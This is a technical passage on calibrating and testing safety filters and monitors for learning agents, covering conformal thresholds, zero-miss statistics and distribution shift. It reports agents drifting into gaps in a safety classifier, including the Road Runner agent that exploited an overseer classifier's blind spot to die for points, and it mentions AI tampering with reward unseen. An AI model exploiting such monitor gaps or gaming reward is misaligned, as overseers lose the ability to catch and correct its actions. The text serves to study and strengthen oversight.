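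Mootz and colleagues had 598 recorded episodes that contained a hazard. They drew one hazard from each, because hazards from the same episode resemble one another. At a 2% target, 0.02 × (598 + 1) is 11.98, which they rounded down, setting the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A hazard can also unfold over several steps, so *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the highest failure probability the model gave at any point in the sequence of actions that led to a spill.

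The same counting can be applied to safe examples to cap false alarms. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this to limit how often a filter interferes with harmless output from a language model. A threshold set this way does not guarantee a limit on misses, which are the more important error to limit when harm is irreversible.

### Calibrating on a few dozen hazards

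Luo, Zhao and colleagues gave an early demonstration in robotics in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023, from work dating to 2021). Their first application warns drivers when an existing program for predicting the movement of surrounding traffic predicts that another car will come too close. They set the alarm threshold with 50 to 70 unsafe situations from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

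Their second application predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and the false alarm rate fell to 4%.

They then replaced the grasp predictor's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but 90–95% of the good grasps set off an alarm. A random score is unrelated to whether a grasp is hazardous, so catching 95% of hazards requires flagging 95% of all grasps. A conformal guarantee alone is therefore not evidence that a boundary is worth using.

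Only the unsafe examples determine the threshold, so the number of safe examples in the dataset doesn't affect it. Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to make hazards look more common than they were, and performance did not change qualitatively. Testers can therefore search specifically for hazards, provided the ones they find are typical.

A person can supply the labels by pressing stop. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 flights in which a camera-guided quadcopter was supposed to pass through a gate. One author watched the videos and stopped 45 of the flights because the quadcopter would probably miss the gate. The warning system raises an alarm if the current camera image is sufficiently closer to the images at which the person pressed stop than to images from safe flights. In 20 repetitions,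 each with 30 stopped and 100 safe flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target at every setting tested.

With so few unsafe flights, setting some aside for calibration noticeably raises the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed. Feldman and colleagues proved that this nearest-neighbour comparison can use the same examples both to define the score and to set the threshold. With 25 unsafe flights, it can guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A conventional classifier that reserves 10 of the 25 for calibration can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or 9.1%.

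The system's reference labels come from one person's decisions to stop, so its guarantee covers the situations in which that person would have intervened. It also counts an alarm as a successful detection even if the alarm comes at the moment the person would have pressed the button. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead includes a minimum warning time in its definition of a miss.

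Designers usually care more about accidents than about misses, and Feldman and colleagues connect the two. If a share β of flights would become unsafe without a filter, at most ε · β become unsafe without an alarm. The reviewer had stopped 52 flights in a second set of 100 simulated flights, so Feldman and colleagues used β = 0.52. To bring unsafe flights down to 5%, they set ε at 0.05/0.52, about 0.096.

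That calculation assumes that every alarm leads to a successful rescue. In a simulated room with four obstacles, 52% of the unfiltered flights crashed, so setting ε at 0.1 should have reduced the crash rate to about 5%. In one batch of 50 flights with a backup controller, 14% still crashed. In a larger test with 500 flights per setting, the crash rates were close to the estimate. In 30 later flights, a real quadcopter passed higher above a table than it would have with the original controller and no longer tried to fly through a ladder.

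### What the average leaves out

The ranking argument rests on one assumption, that the new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration examples. This means that their joint probability is the same whatever order they are listed in. The assumption fails if the hazards the agent meets in use differ from those in the calibration sample, which can happen once learning changes where the agent goes.

Feldman and colleagues tested a simple case of this failure in the room with obstacles, with a target miss rate of 5%. When all the calibration flights started in the lower half of the room, the miss rate rose as more of the test flights started in the upper half and hit obstacles there. When a quarter of the calibration flights came from the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of where the test flights started. The calibration sample had to include some examples of each kind of crash,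 but their proportions didn't have to match those in the test.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over all hazards, and the rate for some of them can be much higher. In the maze, the filter that used the planner's description missed 1.8% of all hazards, just inside its 2% target, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. The block was visible in the camera image, but the planner's description omitted it.

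Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The filter with the safety-trained description had almost the same overall miss rate, 2.1%, but missed only 2.9% of the block hazards. A designer can restore the cap by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of hazard, but each kind then needs 999 examples of its own for a 0.1% target.

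The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, but a designer sets the threshold from only one. If the 99 examples in the earlier calculation are independent, the resulting threshold has a 44% chance of a true miss rate above 5% and a 2.5% chance of one above 10%. Luo and colleagues reported how much the miss rate varied between their random splits and considered the variance very low. For a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test cases, but it is still large relative to the 6% target.

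A designer who wants more assurance about the threshold actually in use can pick a lower one, but this raises more false alarms. With 99 examples, using the second-lowest score instead of the fifth cuts the chance of a true miss rate above 5% from 44% to about 4%. Feng and colleagues describe a general algorithm of this type for Neyman-Pearson classification. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) likewise states its guarantee for a learned barrier function at a chosen confidence over the calibration sample.

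### Thresholds and the goals an agent can reach

How much those false alarms matter depends on what the agent is trying to do. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) measured this in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They trained a safety policy in simulation, then trained a second policy to reach goals while the first could take over. One task was a version of Cart-Pole in which the cart has to move to a given position without dropping the pole or leaving the track.

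The risk score is the estimated number of steps the safety policy would need to bring the system back to a known safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The safety policy takes over when the score rises above one threshold, and hands back control when the score for the goal-seeking action falls below a second threshold.

| Take over above / hand back below | Safety on Cart-Pole | Goals reached |
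|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 steps | no failures in any run | very few |
| 70 / 70 steps | catastrophic | more |
| 70 / 30 steps | at most 27 failures in a run | about 70% |

An agent trained with no safety mechanism reached about 98% of the goals but failed far more often during training. Some of the goals the 70/30 agent did not reach were close to the ends of the track, where any cautious boundary would have turned it back.

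The gap between the two thresholds helped on Cart-Pole because the safety policy kept control until the danger had clearly passed. On a simulated drone, a gap made the system less stable, and equal thresholds gave the best safety, with at most 7 failures in a run of a million steps. Unlike a conformal threshold, these thresholds are not chosen to meet a target miss rate, and the settings that worked on each task had to be found by trial.

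Safety also depended strongly on how well the safety policy had been pretrained. With 70/30 on Cart-Pole, one pretrained safety policy had no failures in three runs, while the worst had more than 25. Every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over. The boundary had therefore detected the danger, but either too late or in a state from which that policy had not learned to recover. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose not to lower the thresholds further, because that would have put more goals out of reach. They suggested training the safety policy more in the states where it failed.

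## What a test with no misses proves

A classifier can only miss a state that is truly unsafe, so the safe states in a test don't help measure its miss rate. A classifier that caught all 100 unsafe states in the ten-thousand-state example would have passed 100 trials, not 10,000. FOCAL's critic had no such trials on the two velocity tasks, because no step was unsafe.

Suppose a tester draws n unsafe states independently from the hazards that the agent will meet, and the classifier catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

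(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the miss rate were above this limit, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one miss. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n for large n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Unsafe states tested, none missed | Exact 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
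| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wants to keep the limit under 0.1% needs about 4,700 unsafe states instead of 3,000.

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact form because it works at any confidence level. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes about 4.6/n.

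*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of 300 hazards involve a pedestrian, a test with no misses bounds the overall miss rate at 1%, but the miss rate for pedestrians only at 9.5%. Miss rates can differ between subgroups, as the maze filter's poor record on the block hazards showed.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. For a safety boundary, the same questions apply to the reference labels. If a simulation stops after five seconds, a state that leads to an accident at six seconds is labeled safe, so the test doesn't count a miss when the boundary also classifies that state as safe.

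### From one hazard to a whole run

A miss rate is a risk per hazard, whereas an operator wants to know the risk over a working life. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 1,000 independent encounters with hazards, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

A boundary that has passed a clean test on 3,000 hazards could still be more likely than not to miss at least one of the first 1,000 it encounters. After n clean tests, the chance of at least one miss in m encounters could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n). If the agent will meet as many hazards as the test contained, that upper limit is 95%, so the test gives almost no assurance that the whole run will be free of misses. Lowering the limit to 5% requires a clean test with about 58 times as many hazards as the agent will meet, or about 58,000 for 1,000 encounters.

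The calculation counts encounters with hazards, not time steps. An agent that keeps well away from danger may need months to reach 1,000.

It also assumes the encounters are independent. If the agent instead meets the same state 1,000 times, the classifier either catches it every time or misses it every time. The chance of at least one miss is then 0.1%, but a run with a miss has 1,000 of them. The expected number of misses is one in both cases.

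### Frames, episodes and distinct hazards

Dependence between samples is a bigger problem in the test itself. If a monitor checks the car heading for the curb ten times a second, and each approach includes three seconds of unsafe driving, 100 approaches produce 3,000 unsafe frames. Entering n = 3,000 in the formula gives a limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene at nearly the same speed, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the next. Counting each approach as one sample gives n = 100 and a limit of 3%.

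The truth lies somewhere in between. If each approach contributes k frames, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two frames of the same approach, the effective number of independent frames is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames carry as much information as about 190 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 1.5%. A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. Without an estimate from an earlier test, the defensible choice is to count each episode once, as a catch if the alarm came early enough to act on and as a miss otherwise.

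Even separate episodes can repeat a hazard. If the 100 approaches were all to the same 20 curbs, they are a fair sample of approaches to those curbs, but for a claim about curbs in general, n is closer to 20 and the limit is about 14%. n should count the units that the tester drew independently from the population the claim covers.

Some violations can be identified only from an episode. For example, a single state is not enough to tell whether a vehicle's average speed over some period was too high. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) therefore label whole trajectories instead of states in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*.

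They also rely on a theorem that covers testing a boundary on the data used to fit it. For a fixed boundary and no violations in N trajectories, it gives the same limit as above. If the designer has fitted d adjustable numbers to those trajectories by convex optimization, a result with no violations gives only the limit that a fresh test with d − 1 violations would give. With 1,000 trajectories and ten adjustable numbers, the 95% limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. A neural network usually has far more adjustable numbers than there are hazards in a test, and its training isn't convex, so zero misses on its training data gives no useful limit, and it has to be tested on hazards that weren't in that data.

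### Where the unsafe examples come from

No one would want to create three thousand independent hazards with a real robot, but a simulator can generate them quickly. The 15-system comparison described earlier, from Derajić's (2026) dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, used between 20,000 and 2 million simulated trajectories per system. The quadrotor's 2 million took 55 seconds on a single graphics card, and no system took longer than 98 seconds.

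The dissertation also reports a hardware test in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a delivery robot. The robot avoided a collision in all ten trials. By the formula above, ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% per trial. Derajić presents the trials only as a demonstration that the system runs on a real robot.

How much the simulated trajectories can prove depends on the simulator and on how much time each simulation covers. Derajić's tests lasted three to five seconds each, so they did not record later violations. In an experiment with the underwater vehicle, when the training labels covered only the next 0.8 seconds, less time than the vehicle needs to brake, 3.94% of the states that the resulting boundary classified as safe were unsafe. When the labels covered two seconds, 0.63% were unsafe. A test that covered only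 0.8 seconds would probably have missed much of this difference.

Running many simulations also doesn't help if every starting state is safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports 286 failures in 100,000 simulated encounters between two cars in a narrow passage. Every run started from a state that was safe by construction, so the failures measure how well the controller drives. They don't show whether the boundary would classify an unsafe starting state as safe.

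The same paper certifies, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that at most 1% of the states in its learned safe region lead to a violation. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 trials without a violation at 95% confidence and 2,292 at the paper's level, less than eight times as many, whereas lowering the limit to 0.1% at the same confidence takes about ten times as many. The limit applies to the share of states called safe that lead to a violation, not to the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe states called safe.

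Without a simulator, a designer can look in safe recordings for substitutes for unsafe states. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) computes the distances between all the states in an expert's demonstrations, picks out those at the edge of the recorded set, and uses them as unsafe examples, so nobody has to visit a dangerous state. This is a reasonable way to train a cautious boundary, but some of these examples may be safe states that the expert had no reason to go beyond. Catching all of them proves that the boundary encloses the demonstrations, but measuring a miss rate requires states that really are unsafe.

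### Reweighting a balanced sample

A tester with a simulator still has to decide where to start the runs. Uniform sampling yields few states from whichever side of the boundary covers less of the state space. Derajić avoided this problem with the half-and-half draw described earlier, a form of stratified sampling. A miss rate combines the two halves, so the tester must first weight each half by its side's share of the state space.

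Let v be the share of the state space that the boundary calls safe, a the share of the states called safe that are unsafe, and b the share of the states called unsafe that are unsafe. Then

miss rate = va / (va + (1 − v)b)

The table applies this to two of Derajić's systems.

| | Quadrotor | Landing rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state space called safe (v) | 92% | 24% |
| Unsafe among states called safe (a) | 1.07% | 1.17% |
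| Unsafe among states called unsafe (b) | 90% | 94% |
| Miss rate with the halves simply pooled | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Miss rate after reweighting | 12% | 0.4% |

Pooling makes the two boundaries look equally good, although one misses its unsafe states at about thirty times the rate of the other.

The rule of three is also easy to misapply to this kind of sample. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 states from each side of a boundary like the quadrotor's and finds 900 unsafe states on the side called unsafe and none on the side called safe. The 1,000 draws from the side called safe put an upper limit of 0.3% on a. With v at 92% and b at 90%, the limit on the miss rate is 3.7%. Setting n = 900 would give a limit of 0.33%, which is wrong because an unsafe state drawn from the side called unsafe can't be a miss, however bad the boundary is.

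The same kind of correction recovers the precision from a sample balanced by reference label. In general, each group of states should get a weight equal to its share in use divided by its share in the sample. Derajić's shares are volumes of the state space, but for a working agent they should reflect how often it visits each region.

Weighting by volume can also hide a badly misplaced boundary. *Contract2Reach* (2026) compares two learned boundaries on a benchmark with 40 state variables. The competing method, MPC-DeepReach, scored best on the volume-based measures, including the false-safe rate, but on some two-dimensional slices through the state space it put the boundary in entirely the wrong place. These slices take up a negligible part of the space, so the errors hardly changed the averages, but an agent operating on such a slice would encounter them constantly. It is therefore worth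 sampling states near the boundary as a separate group and reporting that group's unweighted error rate.

### Asking about things that haven't happened

Simulation can provide the labels only if someone can specify what counts as a failure. If a person has to judge instead, they must see unsafe behaviour to label it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people hypothetical trajectories generated by a model, a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

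ReQueST starts by learning a model of how the environment behaves, from data that an agent collects without any feedback. It then searches for trajectories worth asking about, by maximizing

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, J measures how useful a label for it would be, and p is its probability under the learned model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses them to plan its actions. There are four kinds of query, each with its own J:

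- trajectories on which the networks disagree most
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add unsafe examples
- trajectories that differ most from those already labelled

The safety test used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner close to it during deployment. ReQueST learned to classify 100% of the unsafe states as unsafe without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines used feedback only on trajectories that the agent had followed from the training corner. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of deployments.

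A computer program simulated the user and gave perfect labels, and each result is an average over three random seeds. All the unsafe states lay in the same trap, so the test covered only one distinct hazard. A perfect score therefore shows only that the networks had learned where that trap was.

The task was also easy for ReQueST because a query could jump from the start to any point on the map. A state was just a pair of coordinates, λ was set to zero, and each query was limited to a single step. The paper describes the setup as a sanity check in which the baselines were bound to do badly because they rarely came near the trap. When training and deployment started in the same corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

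The other domains show more clearly what the queries contribute. In a car racing game with images as input, removing the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road without them. Free jumps no longer worked there because the synthesized images became incomprehensible, so the queries had to stay within trajectories that were possible under the learned model. The queries can therefore only cover hazards that the model can depict. The model was trained on random driving, which could go off the road, so only the labelling stage ruled out visits to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggested replacing the random driving with safe demonstrations by people.

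### The same method with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) followed that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples. In one version, it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the researchers used the recordings to train a model that generated video of what would happen next. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching 700 generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The instructions were to drop the curve to its lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the labels included a safety margin.

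The ReQueST agent had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a conventional reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent was less capable, averaging two apples per episode against the conventional agent's three. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes while exploring. When the researchers deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before, even though it had learned to avoid the edge from a model trained without any examples of someone going over it.

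That worked because a person can see the edge before reaching it. As a counterexample, Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is hardly any intermediate state between a firm grip and a broken cup. Practising with plastic cups might help. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognize unsafe states, which may not hold for future AI systems that tamper with their own reward in ways people can't see.

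The learned simulator was good enough to train the agent but not to test it. Testing the finished agent there would have meant running it thousands of times and counting the falls, but the generated video didn't stay coherent over a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough.

Testing the learned reward on its own was not much better. Rahtz and colleagues held back some of the labelled clips, including clips near apples, near hazards and near neither. The error on these clips correlated relatively poorly with the agent's performance. One reason was that the contractors' curves were inconsistent, since distances were hard to judge in blurred video. Another was that the clips came from random or deliberately extreme behaviour and didn't necessarily cover the states that the trained agent later explored. The team therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the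 "real" arena and measuring their performance, which they acknowledge is not an option where a fall does real damage.

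## How a learning agent changes the error rates

Rahtz and colleagues' held-out test clips were a poor guide partly because the trained agent went to places the clips didn't show. Any fixed test set for a safety boundary can go out of date in this way, because training changes which states the agent visits. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term feedback covariate shift for this situation, in which a policy learned from past observations affects later data. Even if the classifier still gives the same answer for every state, its miss rate can change, because that rate is an average over the hazards the agent meets.

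### From 0.1% to 91% with the same classifier

Suppose an untrained agent attempts 10,000 hazardous actions in a million steps, and the classifier catches 9,990 of them. The ten it misses all come from one narrow kind of situation that its training data didn't cover. A tester who samples these hazards will measure a miss rate of 0.1%.

As the agent learns, its attempts at the hazards that the classifier catches fall by a factor of 1,000, because every blocked action reduces its reward. It gets no such penalty in the gap, where the classifier misses hazards, so its attempts there stay the same. In the last column, the gap also happens to lead to reward, and the agent goes there ten times as often.

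| Per million steps | Untrained | Avoids blocked actions | Also drawn to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards the classifier catches | 9,990 | 10 | 10 |
| Hazards in the gap (missed) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 50% | 91% |

In the middle column, the miss rate is 500 times higher than before, but the agent does no more harm because it has only stopped trying actions that the filter would have blocked. In the last column, harm also rises tenfold. Reports of a working agent's miss rate should therefore include the number of misses per million steps.

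A tester who knew how the mix of hazards would change could correct for it by reweighting the old data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, give the identity for single decisions:

risk of new policy = average over old data of [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] · loss

Here x is the situation, a is the action, and each π is the probability that a policy takes that action there. The same logic applies to the table, where hazards in the gap go from 0.1% of all hazards to 91%. Each one in the old sample should therefore count 909 times, which turns the measured 0.1% into 91%. But a sample of 1,000 old hazards has a 37% chance of containing none from the gap, in which case the corrected estimate is zero. The identity also assumes that the policy doesn't influence which situations come up. A robot's actions determine its next state, so the ratios multiply along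 a trajectory and soon become too extreme to be useful.

### Why the agent ends up in the gap

An agent can find a gap in the safety boundary by accident, but selecting the action with the lowest estimated risk makes this much more likely. Suppose ten actions each carry a 20% risk of failure, and a critic's estimates have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 12% on average. A filter with a threshold of 15% would usually pass that action, although its true risk is still 20%.

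*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how this error grows. An estimate that is too low spreads to earlier states through the critic's recursion. Dangerous states then look safe, and the agent explores them if they seem to offer high reward. Gao and colleagues checked two established methods for training agents under a cost limit. They compared each critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and found the estimates consistently too low across several environments.

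*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had reported the same bias in an agent that learns from stored data. It corrects for this with an upper confidence bound on the cost, which makes an action look riskier when the critic's estimate is uncertain. Gao and colleagues instead keep a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost, and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. This significantly reduced violations in their experiments, but the memory is empty until the agent first incurs a cost.

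FOCAL's miss rates in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* already include the effect of selection, because they come from actions the agent executed.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

The founding experiment on this problem used three Atari games. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an outcome that a human overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they picked an outcome for each:

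- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

The agent could avoid all of these by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games and dead ends rarely mattered.

One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier to imitate these decisions, choosing its threshold to try to eliminate false negatives. Their method was to start with a threshold so low that the classifier blocks far too many actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the game. The classifier then replaced the human for 12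 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the classifier caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

Zero misses in Pong is stronger evidence if the agent tested the boundary often. Once the agent had learned the game, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Ten million frames of such play contain roughly 100 attempts, and by the rule of three, stopping all of them only shows that the miss rate is below about 3%. An agent that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone provided a better test. The classifier stopped every attempt by that agent and by several agents with other designs.

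The team also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. So the mix of hazards can keep changing long after an agent's score has levelled off.

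### The failure in Road Runner

A flaw in Road Runner rewards an agent for losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. The classifier was supposed to block these deaths, and for most of the run it did, apart from a few brief rises in the death rate. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

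The agent had found another way to gain points by dying, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the classifier's training examples. It found this without any concept of deception, by trying many actions at random. The classifier failed to block some fatal ones, and the agent repeated them because they earned points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The earlier rises in the death rate had coincided with lower scores, so those were ordinary misses that the reward did not reinforce.

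The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, or about 100 deaths per million frames, compared with 0.005 per frame without oversight. They added no pictures of the new place, so labelling mistakes had probably contributed to the failure along with the unfamiliar scene.

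An evaluation that ended at 15 million frames would have measured a very low death rate for the first classifier. A longer run of the same kind of play might not have revealed the gap in the classifier, because the death rate rose only when the agent learned that it could earn more reward by exploiting that gap.

### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a short formula. The overseer's time is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, so the second number depends on how many catastrophic ones the classifier needs and how rare they are:

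C = t · ρ · N

The total time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The low value of ρ reflects an untrained agent that repeatedly entered the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away and ρ was around 100,000. As the agent gets better at avoiding the zone, a person has to watch it for longer to learn about the boundary. If the overseer had started with the trained agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

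Testing takes even more labeling time. To limit the miss rate to 0.1%, a test must include 3,000 hazards and miss none of them. At the rate hazards appeared early in Pong, a person could label that many in under five days of continuous work, but it would take more than seven years with the careful agent because it encounters hazards so rarely.

Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes, which would lower ρ. They also suggest calling the human only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar states. The rule that decides when to call the human must then never overlook a new hazard, so the problem of false negatives moves to that rule.

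### Blocked actions leave no label

While a person oversees the agent, that person judges every action it proposes. Once a classifier takes over, the only labels come from the outcomes of actions it allows, so no one finds out when it blocks a safe action.

If classifier A from the ten-thousand-state example had been running as a filter, its log would contain two harmful outcomes among the 9,502 states it passed and no outcomes for the 498 it flagged. If all the flagged states were unsafe, the miss rate is 2 in 500, or 0.4%. If none were, it is 100%. The true rate was 2%, but the log only narrows it to that range. The false-alarm rate and the precision of the alarms are also unknown, and only the precision of the safe label can still be measured.

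Lenders have the same difficulty, because they see repayments only from people whose loans they approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone would repay, but the current model rejects a group that makes up 90% of applicants. Retraining on complete records would lead the lender to accept everybody. Retraining on records from only the accepted 10% pushes the model to the opposite end of its permitted range, where it rejects the large group even more firmly, although the applicants themselves never change. The paper's remedy requires outside knowledge of limits on how likely the rejected applicants are to repay.

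*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a shield that improves as the agent explores. The designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are, so the shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience. At first the estimates are so uncertain that a cautious shield rejects nearly every action. It can't distinguish an action with a known risk from an untried one, and blocking both prevents the agent from collecting the data needed to distinguish them.

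The paper's solution is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including the forbidden ones. In two of the five simulated environments, this exploration uncovered better routes that agents confined to the shield missed.

Even with the extra exploration, the missing data reduced the agent's reward. In one of those two environments, the task is to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The final policies trained with the adaptive shield were unsafe in 3.9% of episodes and earned an average reward of 8.27. With a shield given the true probabilities, agents were unsafe in a similar share of episodes, 4.5%, but earned 19.86. Agents with no shield were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned 30.35.

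Random unshielded steps make sense in a simulator or where mistakes do little harm, but they defeat the purpose of a boundary that guards against irreversible harm. Saunders and colleagues mention an alternative for slower tasks, in which the system blocks any unfamiliar action and a person judges it later. This provides the label without the agent taking the action, provided the person can tell what would have happened.

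### Testing on the agent's own states

The direct way to fix an outdated test set is to collect a new one from the current policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that calibration data for a conformal threshold support a guarantee for the policy that produced them, and that the next policy produces different trajectories. Saunders and colleagues also propose bringing the human back for further rounds of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

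Such a test takes longer because a trained agent meets fewer hazards. In the last column of the opening table, the agent meets 110 per million steps, so a tester needs about 27 million steps to see 3,000 hazards. The untrained agent would meet that many in 300,000 steps. If the filter is the only protection during the test, about 2,700 of the 3,000 hazards become accidents, so the test should be run in a simulator or supervised by a person who can stop the agent.

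The result also applies only to the policy the tester ran. If the agent keeps learning, it can discover a gap after the test, as the Road Runner agent did late in its run.

### Watching for errors in the world model

A continuous monitor could detect when the agent has entered unfamiliar states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggested considering disagreement between several critics when choosing actions. The idea is that separately trained networks will give similar estimates where they had plenty of training data and different estimates elsewhere.

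Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that such networks can agree and all be wrong. They studied safety filters that rely on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot will observe next. In one experiment, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement score of one existing filter hardly changed before the car hit an obstacle. A second filter checked whether its critic's successive estimates were consistent, and they were, because the critic had learned from the same faulty model.

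Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the most dangerous state within it. To set the radius, it uses the rule

α_next = α_now + λ(α_target − err)

where err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and a smaller α gives a larger radius. With the paper's settings, a target of 0.2 and λ of 0.05, one excessive error lowers α by 0.04, and each acceptable one raises it by 0.01. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time.

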